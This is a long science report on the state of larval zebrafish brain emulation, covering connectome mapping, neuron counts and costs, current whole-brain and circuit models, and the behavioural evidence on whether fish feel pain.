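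The teams first filmed the larva's brain during a series of visual tasks, then fixed, cut and photographed the same brain and aligned the two sets of images. Chen (2026) reports in a conference abstract, *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain*, that both activity and connections are available for a majority of the neurons. The fish seems to be the one in ZAPBench. The age, the tasks and several of the researchers are the same, and Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that a connectome of the ZAPBench fish was forthcoming. ZAPBench also covers just over half of the neurons counted in Fish Fire&Wire, which fits Chen's description.

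The images also include sense organs, blood vessels, glia (the brain's supporting cells) and the connections between nerves and muscle. This should let researchers follow a signal from the eye or skin to the tail.

It is hard to tell how much of the map is finished. Janelia says the project has produced the first whole-brain connectome of a vertebrate, but also that the work "is not yet complete". Proofreaders are spending about 35 person-years on it. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 70,000 hours, or half an hour for each of 140,000 neurons. This is in the middle of the range that Petkova and colleagues found, so the plan looks realistic and seems to allow time to check every neuron.

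Janelia expected to release a "relatively complete" snapshot of the draft by the end of July, presumably July 2026. There appears to have been no public announcement of its release since then, but it may well have been shared privately, since laboratories can apply for access to the current version. Janelia gives no figure for the share of neurons or synapses that people have checked.

Groups that get access must agree not to submit papers or preprints that use the data before 1 December 2027. They are also asked not to share the data and to state which snapshot they used, because the map will keep changing as proofreaders correct it. The embargo applies to papers, so a group could presumably build a model before then, but outsiders would have little chance to check it.

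Members of the project have begun to present results at conferences. *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra- Regions*, a 2026 abstract from Harvard, uses a dataset called Fish 2.03, which looks like a version of the same map. The abstract reports loops among the hindbrain neurons that command movement, as well as a longer loop between the pallium and a region called the preglomerular complex.

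### Why the neuron counts differ

The published numbers for a larval zebrafish brain vary so much partly because they count different things.

| Source | Age | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanichelli and colleagues | 5–7 dpf | about 100,000 | Neurons in the brain, without the spinal cord |
| 2022 dataset | 5 dpf | about 122,000 | Probable cell nuclei |
| Petkova and colleagues | 7 dpf | 187,053 | Cell bodies in the brain, spinal cord and nearby ganglia |
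| Petkova and colleagues | 7 dpf | at least 116,000 | Those cell bodies with detected synapses |
| Fish Fire&Wire | 6 dpf | about 140,000 | Neurons |

Petkova and colleagues' two figures show how much the neuron count depends on the definition of a neuron. Of their 187,053 cell bodies, 110,000 had a dendrite that received at least one synapse. Another 6,000 had no incoming synapses but had an axon that made at least one. The team counted these 116,000 as neurons. The other 71,000 include glia, immature neurons, and neurons whose branches the software had failed to attach, so better tracing would raise the neuron count. A total of 140,000 would be consistent with these data.

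Immature neurons complicate cell counts at this age. Petkova and colleagues examined the two clusters of nerve cells that carry signals from the water-flow sensors along the fish's trunk. In each, they found about 75 mature neurons and about 50 that had not yet formed significant connections, so a count of either 75 or 125 would be reasonable.

The choice of neuron count affects whether a model qualifies as an emulation. A model with 100,000 neurons would include the whole brain by the lowest count in the table, but only 71% of it by Fish Fire&Wire's count. Zanichelli and colleagues require 90%.

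### What a connectome costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, including preparing and slicing the tissue, imaging, automatic tracing and proofreading. At that price, mapping a brain of 140,000 neurons would cost about $14 million, and mapping one of 100,000 would cost $10 million. These figures don't include recording the fish's activity or building a model.

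The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million for the worm's 300 or so neurons. At the same rate, the fish would have cost $2.3 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the price could approach $1 per neuron by 2030, though that would require a hundredfold fall in about five years. At $1 per neuron, another larva would cost about $140,000, and laboratories could afford to map dozens of them. Even at $100 per neuron, a large foundation or a well-funded startup could afford the $14 million for one larva, so cost alone is unlikely to keep people from mapping fish.

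Proofreading would probably cost more than $100 per neuron in a larger animal such as a mouse, because its neurons are larger and more complicated and would take longer to proofread. Even at $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion.

### What a finished map would leave out

A perfect connectome would still lack many of the numbers that a model needs, starting with the strength of each synapse. Modellers often substitute the number of synapses between two neurons for the strength of their connection. If a neuron receives ten synapses from neuron A and five from neuron B, a model that counts synapses would give A twice the influence. But if each of B's synapses has twice the effect of each of A's, A and B have equal influence, and the model will mispredict when the neuron fires.

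The effect of a synapse also depends on the receptors in the receiving cell, and standard electron microscopy shows very little about which ones are there. Glutamate usually excites neurons, for example, but some cells in the vertebrate retina have a receptor that makes them less active when glutamate arrives. The images also don't show which ion channels a neuron has, and these affect how easily it fires.

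Electrical synapses, where tiny channels let current pass between cells without a chemical transmitter, are another gap. Some large ones are visible in zebrafish, such as those onto the Mauthner cells, the pair of giant neurons that trigger fast escapes. But many are easy to miss, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that even worm connectomes often record them incompletely. If an electrical synapse is missing from the diagram, two neurons that fire together could look unconnected.

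Chemicals that diffuse through the brain can act on a cell without a synapse at the receiving end. The reconstruction with labelled neuromodulatory cells shows which neurons can release dopamine and where their branches go, but not how far the dopamine spreads or which cells respond to it. This also limits what a connectome can rule out. Petkova and colleagues specify that their search for links to the vagus nerve counts against control through synapses. The midbrain neurons might still affect the heart by releasing a substance that diffuses to nearby cells.

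Expansion microscopy could provide some of this information. Researchers swell the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve much finer detail, and they can keep the fluorescent labels that identify particular proteins. They have expanded whole larvae up to 5 days after fertilization, but nobody has yet used the method to produce a connectome of the entire zebrafish brain.

The remaining problem is that each map describes one fish. Hildebrand and colleagues found that the large-scale layout is very regular. A computer compared the shapes and positions of 22 pairs of axons on the left and right sides of one brain and matched all but one pair correctly. Finer wiring may vary much more. In worms of the same age and sex, which have the same set of neurons, up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between individuals.

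Petkova and colleagues found that, in the larva they mapped, the neurons that detect water flow had different preferences on the left and right sides of the hindbrain. This might make the fish more sensitive to water circulating anticlockwise around its body. The difference could be a feature of the species or an accident of how that one larva developed. Finding out would require mapping the same circuit in more fish.

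## What can present models of this brain reproduce?

Published models of the larval zebrafish brain either use measured wiring for one small circuit or cover most of the brain without measured wiring. The small models can reproduce a reflex. The large ones forecast brain activity up to half a minute ahead, with moderate success. No published model appears to combine measured wiring with coverage of most of the brain, so nobody has yet built a minimal emulation of it.

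### A circuit that holds the eyes still

A brief burst of neural activity turns a larva's eyes to one side, where they stay for several seconds. Neurons in the hindbrain convert the burst into a lasting signal that keeps the eye muscles pulling. Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, built a model of this circuit directly from its wiring.

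One map covers part of one side of the hindbrain, about 3% of the brain's volume, in a larva six days after fertilization. Skilled players of Eyewire, an online game, corrected the software's tracing, and professional analysts checked their work. The map has 2,884 neurons, some of them only fragments, and 75,163 synapses. A clustering program found 540 neurons that connect to one another in loops and split them into one group for eye movements and another for body movements. The working model has only about 340 neurons, made up of the 289 in the eye group and 54 that carry their signals towards the eye muscles.

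Each neuron *i* has a firing rate *r*, which changes according to a linear equation:

τ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ

A neuron's rate falls towards zero over a time τ unless input from other neurons keeps it up. Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, which the team estimated from synapse counts:

Wᵢⱼ = ±β Nᵢⱼ / Σₖ Nᵢₖ

Nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses that *j* makes onto *i*, and the denominator is the total number that *i* receives from all neurons. β is a single number that scales every connection. If a neuron receives 200 synapses and 10 come from one partner, that partner's weight is 0.05β. The sign is negative for a class of neurons that earlier work had identified as inhibitory and that receive balance signals from the inner ear. It is positive for all others.

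The loops are what make the signal last. With τ at 1 second, an isolated neuron would lose most of its activity within a couple of seconds. But suppose a pattern of activity passes through the connections and comes back at 90% of its original strength. The circuit then has to make up only a tenth of the usual loss, so the pattern fades ten times more slowly:

τ / (1 − λ) = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 seconds

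Here λ, the leading eigenvalue of W, is the fraction that comes back. Vishwanathan and colleagues chose τ and β so that the model's activity faded about as slowly as it does in real fish.

The researchers tested the model by giving it three short bursts of input, 7 seconds apart, to imitate rapid eye movements. They measured how strongly each neuron's firing depended on eye position and compared the results with calcium recordings from 20 other larvae. Because the recordings came from different fish, they could compare groups of neurons but not individual ones. The groups matched quite well. The balance neurons hardly responded to eye position, the neurons that hold the signal varied widely, and the neurons nearest the eye muscles responded most. The model also predicted two distinct clusters within this last group, which the recordings did not clearly show.

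The team ran two further tests of how much the exact wiring mattered. In the first, they replaced the real synapses with "potential" ones, counted wherever a sending site and a receiving site came within 5 micrometres of each other. The model no longer matched the recordings, so knowing which branches run close together would not have been enough to reproduce them. In the second, they divided the eye neurons into two blocks and randomly shuffled the connections within and between the blocks, without changing how many connections each neuron had. The shuffled model still matched the recordings reasonably well, so a model could pass this test even if many of its individual connections were wrong.

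Zanichelli and colleagues call the model "highly simplified", and it leaves out a lot, including the other half of the brain, body movements and neuromodulators. But it needed very little fitting, and it shows that synapse counts alone can be a useful guide to what a circuit does.

### A simulated fish with a body

The simulation simZFish has the eyes and surroundings that the eye-movement model lacks. Researchers in Switzerland, the United States and Portugal built it to study the optomotor response, the reflex that makes a larva swim along with moving stripes. *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors* (Liu, Loring and Zunino, 2025) describes its body, which is 4 millimetres long and has a jointed trunk, two cameras for eyes and a tail that pushes against simulated water.

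The cameras feed a model retina, which detects motion in four directions. Its output goes to the pretectum, a visual area that combines what the two eyes see. One type of unit there, for example, responds when the scene moves outwards past both eyes. The pretectum then drives two command centres, one for how hard the fish swims and one for which way it turns. Each unit represents a whole population of similar neurons by its average firing rate. In the early pretectum and the command centres, the activity *h* of a unit changes like this:

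hₜ = (1 − α) hₜ₋₁ + α σ(ω(Wxₜ − b))

The unit weights its inputs *x* by the connection strengths W, subtracts a threshold *b* and multiplies the result by a gain ω. The function σ converts this to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter α sets how quickly the unit responds. If α is 0.1 and the output of σ jumps from 0 to 1, the unit's activity climbs to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27. In the early pretectum, α also changes during a swim, to filter out the visual motion that the fish causes by moving.

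Larvae swim in separate bouts, so the simZFish model adds up the drive from the command centre for swimming, plus random noise, until the total crosses a threshold, triggers a bout and resets. The command centres set the odds of going forward, left or right, and a chain of oscillators drives the tail's beating.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the circuit came from earlier calcium recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish and from the behaviour of 38 fish. The simulated larva produces a realistic mix of swims and turns. The researchers also put the circuit into a robot, ZBot, which kept its place in moving water using only vision. Duke University's *Robotic fish unlocks secrets of the brain-body connection* reports that the robot swam up the Chamberonne River in Switzerland.

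simZFish is most useful for experiments that would be nearly impossible in an animal. As Robohub's *Simulated zebrafish and a vision equipped robotic fish* points out, researchers can hardly ever rewire a living fish to see what one connection does. In a simulation they can change a single number and run it again.

However, the researchers inferred simZFish's connections from activity and behaviour rather than tracing them through a brain, and realistic swimming is weak evidence that the connections are right. A virtual zebrafish from Brown University also swims against a current. According to Schrafft, in *Small Wonder*, it uses an artificial neural network that does this without any previous training. The two models produce much the same behaviour through quite different mechanisms, so at least one of them must work differently from the real brain.

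### Forecasting the whole brain

ZAPBench, the dataset and test from Lueckmann and colleagues, covers far more of the brain. A model receives either 4 or 256 scans, about four seconds or four minutes of activity, and predicts the next 32 scans for all 71,721 recorded neurons. It may also use information about what the fish is seeing. The researchers train models on 70% of the data from eight of the nine visual conditions, use another 10% to choose the best versions, and test them on the remaining 20%. They reserve the ninth condition, in which only one side of the scene is lit, for testing.

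The score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the predicted activity  and the recorded activity A:

MAE = average of |Âₙ − Aₙ| over all neurons *n* and all test periods

If a model predicts a brightness change of 0.25 for a neuron and the recording shows 0.30, the error is 0.05. Lueckmann and colleagues compared trained models with two simple baselines. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response from earlier times the fish saw the same stimulus. Most of the trained models had lower errors than both baselines.

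Most models that could combine activity from all the neurons did only about as well as models that treated each neuron separately. This is surprising because neurons in a brain drive one another. The recording may be too slow to capture those influences, or two hours of data may be too little for a model to find them.

The exception is a model by Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*. The other models receive one activity trace per neuron, but this one receives the three-dimensional film itself. It predicts the scan *h* steps ahead from the four most recent scans:

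Ŷₜ₊ₕ = f(Yₜ₋₃, Yₜ₋₂, Yₜ₋₁, Yₜ, h)

The function *f* is a U-Net with about 18 million adjustable weights. A U-Net is a neural network that shrinks an image in stages to combine information from distant regions, then enlarges it again. Software averages the predicted brightness within each neuron's outline to calculate the MAE.

The video model was the most accurate with four scans of input, but with 256 it helped only in certain cases. Cutting the image resolution fourfold did no harm and sometimes helped. Immer and colleagues also trained the model on recordings of other larvae first, with about ten times as much data, but this did not improve the forecasts. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make up for short recordings by pooling data from many fish, although Zanichelli and colleagues think one failed attempt is little evidence of whether pooling could work.

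The video model forecasts one step ahead with an error of 0.0182, and it took 36 hours to train on 16 powerful graphics processors. AI systems have since begun to write forecasting models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes one that repeatedly writes programs, scores them and improves the best. One of its models was competitive with models that use traces but did not beat the video model. *Aster* (2026) describes a later system that matched the error of 0.0182 after two and a half days of work, with a model that needed 190 times less computing.

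An error of 0.0182 is small compared with the range of brightness values, about −0.25 to 1.5, but the MAE can favor models that predict no change. Suppose a neuron has a 40% chance of brightening by 0.5 and otherwise stays the same. A model that predicts no change has an average error of 0.2, while one that predicts the increase has an average error of 0.3. A model can therefore get the best score by never predicting that this neuron will become active.

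### A foundation model that predicts an unfamiliar fish

In *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025), Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology used older whole-brain recordings to try to build one model that works across fish. Software first converted each neuron's calcium signal into the probability that the neuron spiked during each time step of about a third of a second.

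The model uses attention, the method behind large language models. At each step, it updates its description of neuron *n* with a weighted average of information *v* from other neurons and the stimulus:

new information for n = Σₘ aₙₘ vₘ

The weights *a* add up to 1, and the model recalculates them from the current activity. A separate operation then processes each neuron's own past activity. Comparing every neuron with every other would be slow because 100,000 neurons form 10 billion ordered pairs, so the model sorts them into overlapping clusters of a few hundred. With clusters of 300, it would make only about 30 million comparisons.

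Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues tested the model on a fish that wasn't in its training data. Its average error for the next step was below 0.02, and its forecasts stayed stable when it ran on its own predictions. This error can't be compared with ZAPBench's, because it is for predicted spike probabilities, while ZAPBench's is for predicted brightness. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how active the fish was, because if the average spike probability were 0.02, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 0.02.

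A second network used four steps of brain activity to predict the fish's behaviour. For a fish it had not been trained on, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.42 with the actual behaviour, accounting for roughly 18% of the variation. The group also ran this network in reverse to find activity patterns that should produce unusual movements. Researchers could test these patterns in a living larva with optogenetics if they could control enough neurons precisely.

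The model's "dynamic connectome layer" combines information across neurons but contains no measured connectome. The model learns the links between neurons from their activity, so two linked neurons may be physically connected or may only respond to the same stripes.

### Can an accurate forecast reveal the circuit?

An emulation has to work through the same internal mechanisms as the brain. This is hard to check in a real larva because nobody knows its full circuit. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) therefore modelled simZFish instead of a real brain, so they could look up every connection and check whether a forecasting model had found the true circuit.

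They showed the simulated fish four patterns of moving stripes and recorded 36 units from its visual and command areas, collecting 400,000 samples at intervals of a millisecond. Models trained on three patterns and faced the fourth only in a final test. Each had to predict the activity *a* from its value a millisecond earlier and from outside information *x*, which included the visual input and whether the fish was swimming:

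âₜ = f(âₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The models repeated this for 256 steps, using their own predictions as the next input, so errors could build up. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote candidates for *f* as computer programs. A search algorithm scored them and prompted Gemini for variations on the promising ones.

Before testing these programs, the researchers tested the true circuit itself without the visual input. It did worse than a baseline that assumed each unit would stay at its recent average. The moving stripes had kept the recorded activity going, and without that input the true circuit's activity dies away. When the researchers restored the visual input, the error fell almost to zero. A forecasting test that leaves out what the animal sees can therefore rank a correct model below a trivial one.

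The best programs from the unrestricted search were much more accurate than standard forecasting methods on the three stripe patterns used in training. They failed on the fourth, and the connections they implied were wrong. They relied on statistical shortcuts that worked only for the training patterns.

The researchers then gave the search a map of which units were connected, but not how strong the connections were or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. This time the search found models that also worked on the fourth pattern and recovered the signs and approximate strengths of the true connections.

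This is good evidence that a connectome would help people find the right model, and that accurate forecasts of familiar conditions are weak evidence that a model is right. But the task was far easier than it would be in a real fish. The simulated circuit has 36 units, all of them visible every millisecond, and the wiring given to the search was correct. Real recordings are much slower and less complete, and real wiring diagrams contain mistakes. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski recommend that future tests on real brains supply both the wiring and the stimulus, and score models on conditions they have never seen. Fish Fire&Wire should make such tests possible.

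### How the models score

The table compares the zebrafish models with the five requirements for a minimal brain emulation.

| Model | Nearly all neurons | Accurate connectome | Varied cell types | At least point neurons | Timescale of spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-movement circuit | No, about 340 | For its region only | Excitatory and inhibitory only | No, firing rates | No |
| simZFish | No, populations in a few areas | No, inferred | Partly | No, firing rates | Short steps, but mostly no spikes |
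| Video model | Probably not, 71,721 | No | No | No | No, 0.9 seconds |
| Caltech model | Recorded neurons only | No, learned from activity | No | No | No, about 0.3 seconds |
| Models of the simulated fish | No, 36 units | The simulated fish's only | Partly | No, firing rates | Short steps, but no spikes |

None of the present models meets all five criteria. The video model comes closest on the number of neurons, but it would reach 90% of the brain's total only if the lowest estimates of that total are correct. It also has no model neurons in the usual sense, since it predicts the brightness of points in a film.

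No other zebrafish model published by December 2026 appears to qualify either. *Dual-axis attribution of zebrafish tectal microcircuits for energy-efficient and robust neurocomputing* (2026) models several stages from vision to movement, but it groups neurons into 52 categories and gives only the probability that one category connects to another. The Harvard abstract *RECURRENT NETWORKS ACROSS INTER- AND INTRA- REGIONS* analyses circuits from a whole-brain map but doesn't run them as a model. A group with access to Fish Fire&Wire may already have a better model that it can't publish until the embargo ends.

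### How far ahead is the fly?

Models of the fruit fly are much closer to the minimum. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the wiring of a female fly into a network of 172,433 spiking point neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They kept the neuron settings from an earlier model and did not train the network to behave like a fly. Two hand-written rules connected the network to a simulated body. One turned smells and approaching objects into sensory activity, and the other turned motor activity into steps.

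The virtual fly walked around obstacles and reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas. It reached only 18% when the researchers randomised which neurons were connected, while preserving the number and signs of each neuron's connections, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off. Its success therefore depended on both the measured wiring and feedback from its surroundings.

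The fly model's failures are just as relevant to fish. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 known pathways, and seven passed all their criteria. One pathway for escape jumps didn't work until they manually added an electrical synapse missing from the wiring diagram. A smell activated 68% of the neurons in one memory area, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, until they reduced one class of connections to 15% of its original strength. The network satisfies most of the five requirements, but its neurons all have the same settings and differ mainly in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. It is therefore doubtful that the network has enough variety of cell types to count as a minimal emulation.

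### What size of computer would a fish need?

A similar model of the larval zebrafish would fit on an ordinary computer. Petkova and colleagues found about 30 million synapses. A simple program could store each one in 12 bytes, with 4 bytes each for the receiving neuron, the strength of the connection and its delay:

30,000,000 × 12 bytes = 360,000,000 bytes, or 0.36 gigabytes

Even at 100 bytes each, 140,000 neurons would add only 0.014 gigabytes. Researchers already run networks of about this size. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a spiking model of the fly brain with 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections.

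Speed would not be a serious problem either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million calculations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A model larval fish neuron should need less, because it has far fewer synapses. Even at the top of both ranges, 140,000 neurons would need 0.56 trillion calculations per second and 4.2 gigabytes of memory. A good gaming graphics card can do tens of trillions of calculations per second and usually has at least 8 gigabytes.

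The difficulty is choosing the 30 million connection strengths. An average neuron would have about 210 incoming synapses, and their strengths are hard to work out even from ZAPBench's 7,879 scans because many neurons brighten together when the stripes move. If two inputs are always active at the same time, strengths of 3 and 1 predict the same response as strengths of 1 and 3, and more scans of the same behaviour won't show which pair is right. Inputs that the microscope missed make the strengths even harder to work out.

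More recordings would help, but perhaps slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study that trained forecasting models on recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 time steps ahead. From how fast the errors shrank as the data grew, they estimate that reaching 180 steps would take roughly 8,400 worms. That estimate is for an animal with 300 neurons and a model that uses no wiring diagram.

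## What does behaviour show about pain in adult fish?

How much the treatment of an emulated fish matters depends partly on whether real fish feel anything. Most of the evidence comes from adults, especially rainbow trout. Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle reported in *Do fishes have nociceptors?* (2003) that trout have nerve fibres that respond to harmful stimuli. Most were A-delta fibres, whereas C fibres predominate in mammals. Few people now dispute that trout can detect harmful stimuli (nociception), but there is disagreement about whether they also feel pain. Researchers have tried to settle this by watching how injured fish behave.

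### Acid in the lips

For *The Evidence for Pain in Fish* (2003), Lynne Sneddon trained 25 trout to swim to a feeding ring when a light came on. She then anaesthetised them all and treated them in five groups of five. The first group was injected in the lips with dilute acetic acid, the second received the same injection and a dose of morphine, and the third was injected in the lips with harmless salt water. The fourth received only morphine, and the fifth was anaesthetised and handled but given nothing else. After half an hour of recovery, she watched each fish for 15 minutes and offered it food, repeating this until it ate.

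| After treatment | Acid | Acid and morphine | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocking, times per minute | 0.53 | 0.02 | none |
| Rubbing, times per minute | 0.80 | 0.09 | none |
| Gill beats per minute | 93 | about 67 | about 67 |
| Minutes until feeding | about 170 | about 80 | about 80 |

Rocking fish rested on the gravel and tipped from side to side on their front fins. Rubbing fish pushed their lips into the gravel or against the glass. The acid did not change how much the trout swam or how long they spent under cover.

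Sneddon compared the rubbing to the way mammals rub a sore spot, and the delay in feeding to the way they avoid using an injured limb. She argued that such behaviour is too complex to be a simple reflex and concluded that fish appear able to perceive pain.

The control groups make the experiment quite informative. The salt-water group shows that the needle alone did not cause the rubbing, and every group had the anaesthetic, so it can't explain the differences between them. But five fish per group is very few, and the effect of morphine on rocking only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the statistics for gill rate imply eight fish per group, not five.

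### The failed replication

Newby and Stevens repeated the acid test on trout in 2008, and the fish neither rocked nor rubbed. They ate at the first opportunity, 15 minutes after the injection. Only the faster gill beat appeared in both studies. Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2014), in *Can fish really feel pain?*, use this result as a main part of their case against fish pain. (Stevens is one of the co-authors.)

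The two experiments differed in at least two important ways. Sneddon anaesthetised her fish and used 0.1% acid, while Newby and Stevens held theirs still without anaesthetic and used 5%. Sneddon replied that acid fifty times stronger would have destroyed the nerves that detect it. Rose and colleagues answered that she had used 2% acid in another experiment because its effects lasted longer, and that her collaborators had injected carp and zebrafish with 5% or more. They think the anaesthetic is more likely to explain the different results, since a fish recovering from it might have trouble balancing.

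That explanation is incomplete, because Sneddon's control fish received the same anaesthetic and did not rock. The anaesthetic could still have mattered in combination with the acid. Neither side appears to have tested this by varying the anaesthetic and the strength of the acid separately.

Results from other species are mixed too:

- Goldfish injected in the cheek with 0.7% acid, without anaesthetic, all rubbed against the tank wall for more than an hour. Morphine in the water changed how much they did it. This result came from Newby's own group.
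- Only two of five carp rubbed after injections of 5% or 10% acid.
- Adult zebrafish became less active. In *A Novel Behavioral Fish Model of Nociception for Testing Analgesics*, 10% acid in the lips reduced their activity for at least an hour, and 5% had a smaller effect.
- Atlantic cod given 2% acid spent less time under shelter than cod given salt water. But *Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod* reports no difference in gill rate or in stress indicators in the blood.

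Real differences between species could explain this variety, but the variety also makes the test too easy to pass. If rubbing, stillness and leaving shelter can all count as signs of pain, almost any change in behaviour will confirm the hypothesis that fish feel pain. Rose and colleagues accuse researchers in the field of choosing the signs after seeing the results. Researchers could avoid this by publishing in advance which behaviours they expect in a given species.

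### How much does morphine prove?

The dose of morphine is another problem. Sneddon's paper reports injecting 0.1 millilitres of a 0.3 gram per millilitre solution for every 10 grams of fish, or 3,000 milligrams per kilogram. Rose and colleagues say this is ten times the lethal dose for any bird or mammal yet studied. Sneddon later said that the published figure was a mistake and that the true dose was 300 milligrams per kilogram, which is still 150 times the typical dose for a small mammal.

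The trout given morphine swam about as much as the others, so it seems unlikely that they rubbed less simply because a very large dose had sedated them. But Rose and colleagues object that morphine also weakens signals on their way to the brain, so it could make even an unfeeling fish respond less. They also cite a study that found little radioactive morphine in the brain or spinal cord of salmon injected with it.

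Trials of painkillers around surgery don't settle whether fish feel pain either. Schultz reviewed four randomised trials in fish of opioids, the family of drugs that includes morphine. The drugs seemed to reduce some changes in behaviour, but not the changes in blood tests, heart rate or breathing.

### Distraction from fear

A more demanding test is whether an injury interferes with unrelated behaviour. People in pain remember fewer words in memory tests, presumably because the pain distracts them. Sneddon and two colleagues looked for a similar effect in trout, which usually avoid unfamiliar objects.

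In *Novel Object Test* (2003), Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle divided 30 trout equally among three experiments. In each experiment, they injected five fish with 2% acid and five with salt water. They then lowered a brightly coloured tower of Lego Duplo bricks into the tank, about 10 centimetres from the fish's head, and left it there for 15 minutes. They did this five times, an hour apart. The fish in the second experiment had already spent four days getting used to the tower, and all the fish in the third received morphine. The table gives the average share of time that the fish spent more than 10 centimetres from the tower.

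| Experiment | Salt water | Acid |
|---|---|---|
| New object | 77% | 20% |
| Familiar object | 22% | 33% |
| New object, with morphine | 58% | 44% |

Trout given acid largely stopped avoiding the new object. Comparison with the familiar object shows that the control fish had avoided the new one because it was new, rather than because they avoided all piles of bricks. Morphine restored much of the usual caution in the fish given acid, though it also made the control fish a little bolder.

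This is much better evidence than rubbing, because a local reflex in the lips would not explain why a fish stops avoiding Lego. The fish given acid also approached the new object sooner than the control fish did, which suggests they weren't just too sluggish to leave. The samples are again small, and some of the tests treat 25 observations of five fish as if they came from 25 different fish, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

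A follow-up in 2009 used the smell of injured trout skin, a sign that a predator may be near. According to Rose and colleagues, acid changed the fish's behaviour in some conditions but not others. They also point out that acid leaking from the lips could have reached the nostrils and interfered with the smell. Such interference can't explain the Lego result, which depended on sight. A later review, *Evolution of nociception and pain* (2019), lists poorer performance on competing tasks as one reason to think that fish very probably feel pain.

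### Giving up food, and paying for a painkiller

If an animal will give up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus, and gives up more as the stimulus gets worse, it may be weighing one against the other. In 2008, Millsopp and Laming tested this by giving goldfish electric shocks in the part of the tank where they fed. The fish made fewer attempts to feed as the shocks grew stronger, and more attempts when they had gone longer without food. The researchers thought this trade-off might involve some sort of conscious decision.

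The experiment shows that avoiding shocks is not an all-or-nothing reflex in goldfish. It is less clear that the shocks hurt. Electricity excites every kind of nerve, as Rose and colleagues note, so a fish might avoid shocks because they startle it or disrupt its swimming. *Current Methods to Investigate Nociception and Pain in Zebrafish* (Ohnesorge, Heinl and Lewejohann, 2021) also cautions that zebrafish would encounter little like these shocks in nature. The same experiment with heat or acid would give more convincing evidence of pain.

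Many people find an experiment on adult zebrafish the most persuasive. Sneddon has described giving the fish a choice between a bare chamber and a furnished one, which they normally preferred. After an acid injection, they spent more time in the bare chamber if its water contained a painkiller. The fish seemed to give up pleasant surroundings for relief.

However, Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, describe this work as unpublished, and there still appears to be no full report of it, so others can't check how many fish took part or how large the effect was. The result may also have a simpler explanation. If acid makes a zebrafish restless until a drug numbs its nerves, the fish would tend to swim around until it reached the treated water and settle there, without having sought relief. Researchers could test this by removing the drug and seeing whether a newly injured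 fish returned to the bare chamber. If it did, that would at least show that it had learned where relief was.

### Learning to avoid harm

Fish learn about harmful events quickly. In angling experiments from 1970, carp became harder to catch after a single experience with a hook. But being caught also involves exhaustion and handling, so the carp may have been avoiding those. Adult zebrafish can learn to avoid mild shocks of 3 to 5 volts by moving away in time.

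In an experiment by Zerbolio and Royalty, goldfish learned to jump over a hurdle to change a pair of lights. Whether the lights matched signalled whether a shock was coming, and jumping switched them from the combination that predicted a shock to the one that predicted safety. Mason and Lavery, who describe the experiment, call it extraordinary. The fish had to learn an action that changed the warning, which is harder than learning to flee a place where they had been shocked.

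### The sceptics' case

Rose and colleagues accept that fish respond to injury, sometimes in complicated ways, but their central claim is that none of these responses requires feeling. They cite experiments on decerebrate rats, which have had the brain above the midbrain removed. When such a rat gets an injection, it squeals, tries to bite the syringe and licks the wound, much as an intact rat would. People can also do complex things without apparent awareness, such as climbing or driving while asleep. It is therefore a poor definition of pain to count any response more complex than a simple reflex.

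Rose and colleagues do not think learning to avoid harmful stimuli is enough to show pain, because decerebrate mammals and fish without a forebrain can do it. They want researchers to show that a test distinguishes pain from nociception before using it on fish. They suggest researchers could begin by checking, in mammals, whether the behaviour depends on the parts of the cortex involved in human pain.

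They also argue that injured fish often behave far too normally for animals in pain. After surgeons opened the skulls of goldfish, the fish began eating at their first chance, 15 minutes later, and ate as fast as unhandled fish. Nesting smallmouth bass that had radio transmitters surgically implanted went back to guarding their young within minutes of release.

This second argument is weaker than the first. Rose and colleagues themselves say that fighting elk and elephant seals often show no sign of their injuries, and that badly hurt people sometimes report no pain. If behaviour is such a poor guide to pain, normal behaviour is weak evidence of its absence. The evidence is also less uniform than they suggest. In a koi study they cite, fish were less active and fed less eagerly after abdominal surgery unless they had received the opioid butorphanol. Sneddon cites a study in which smallmouth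 bass did not return to their nests after anglers caught and released them.

Key (2015) draws the same distinction between behaviour and experience, but also concludes that fish feel nothing, mainly because they have no cerebral cortex. The behavioural objection doesn't depend on that claim, since a person could think that fish have brains capable of feeling pain and still find the trout experiments unconvincing.

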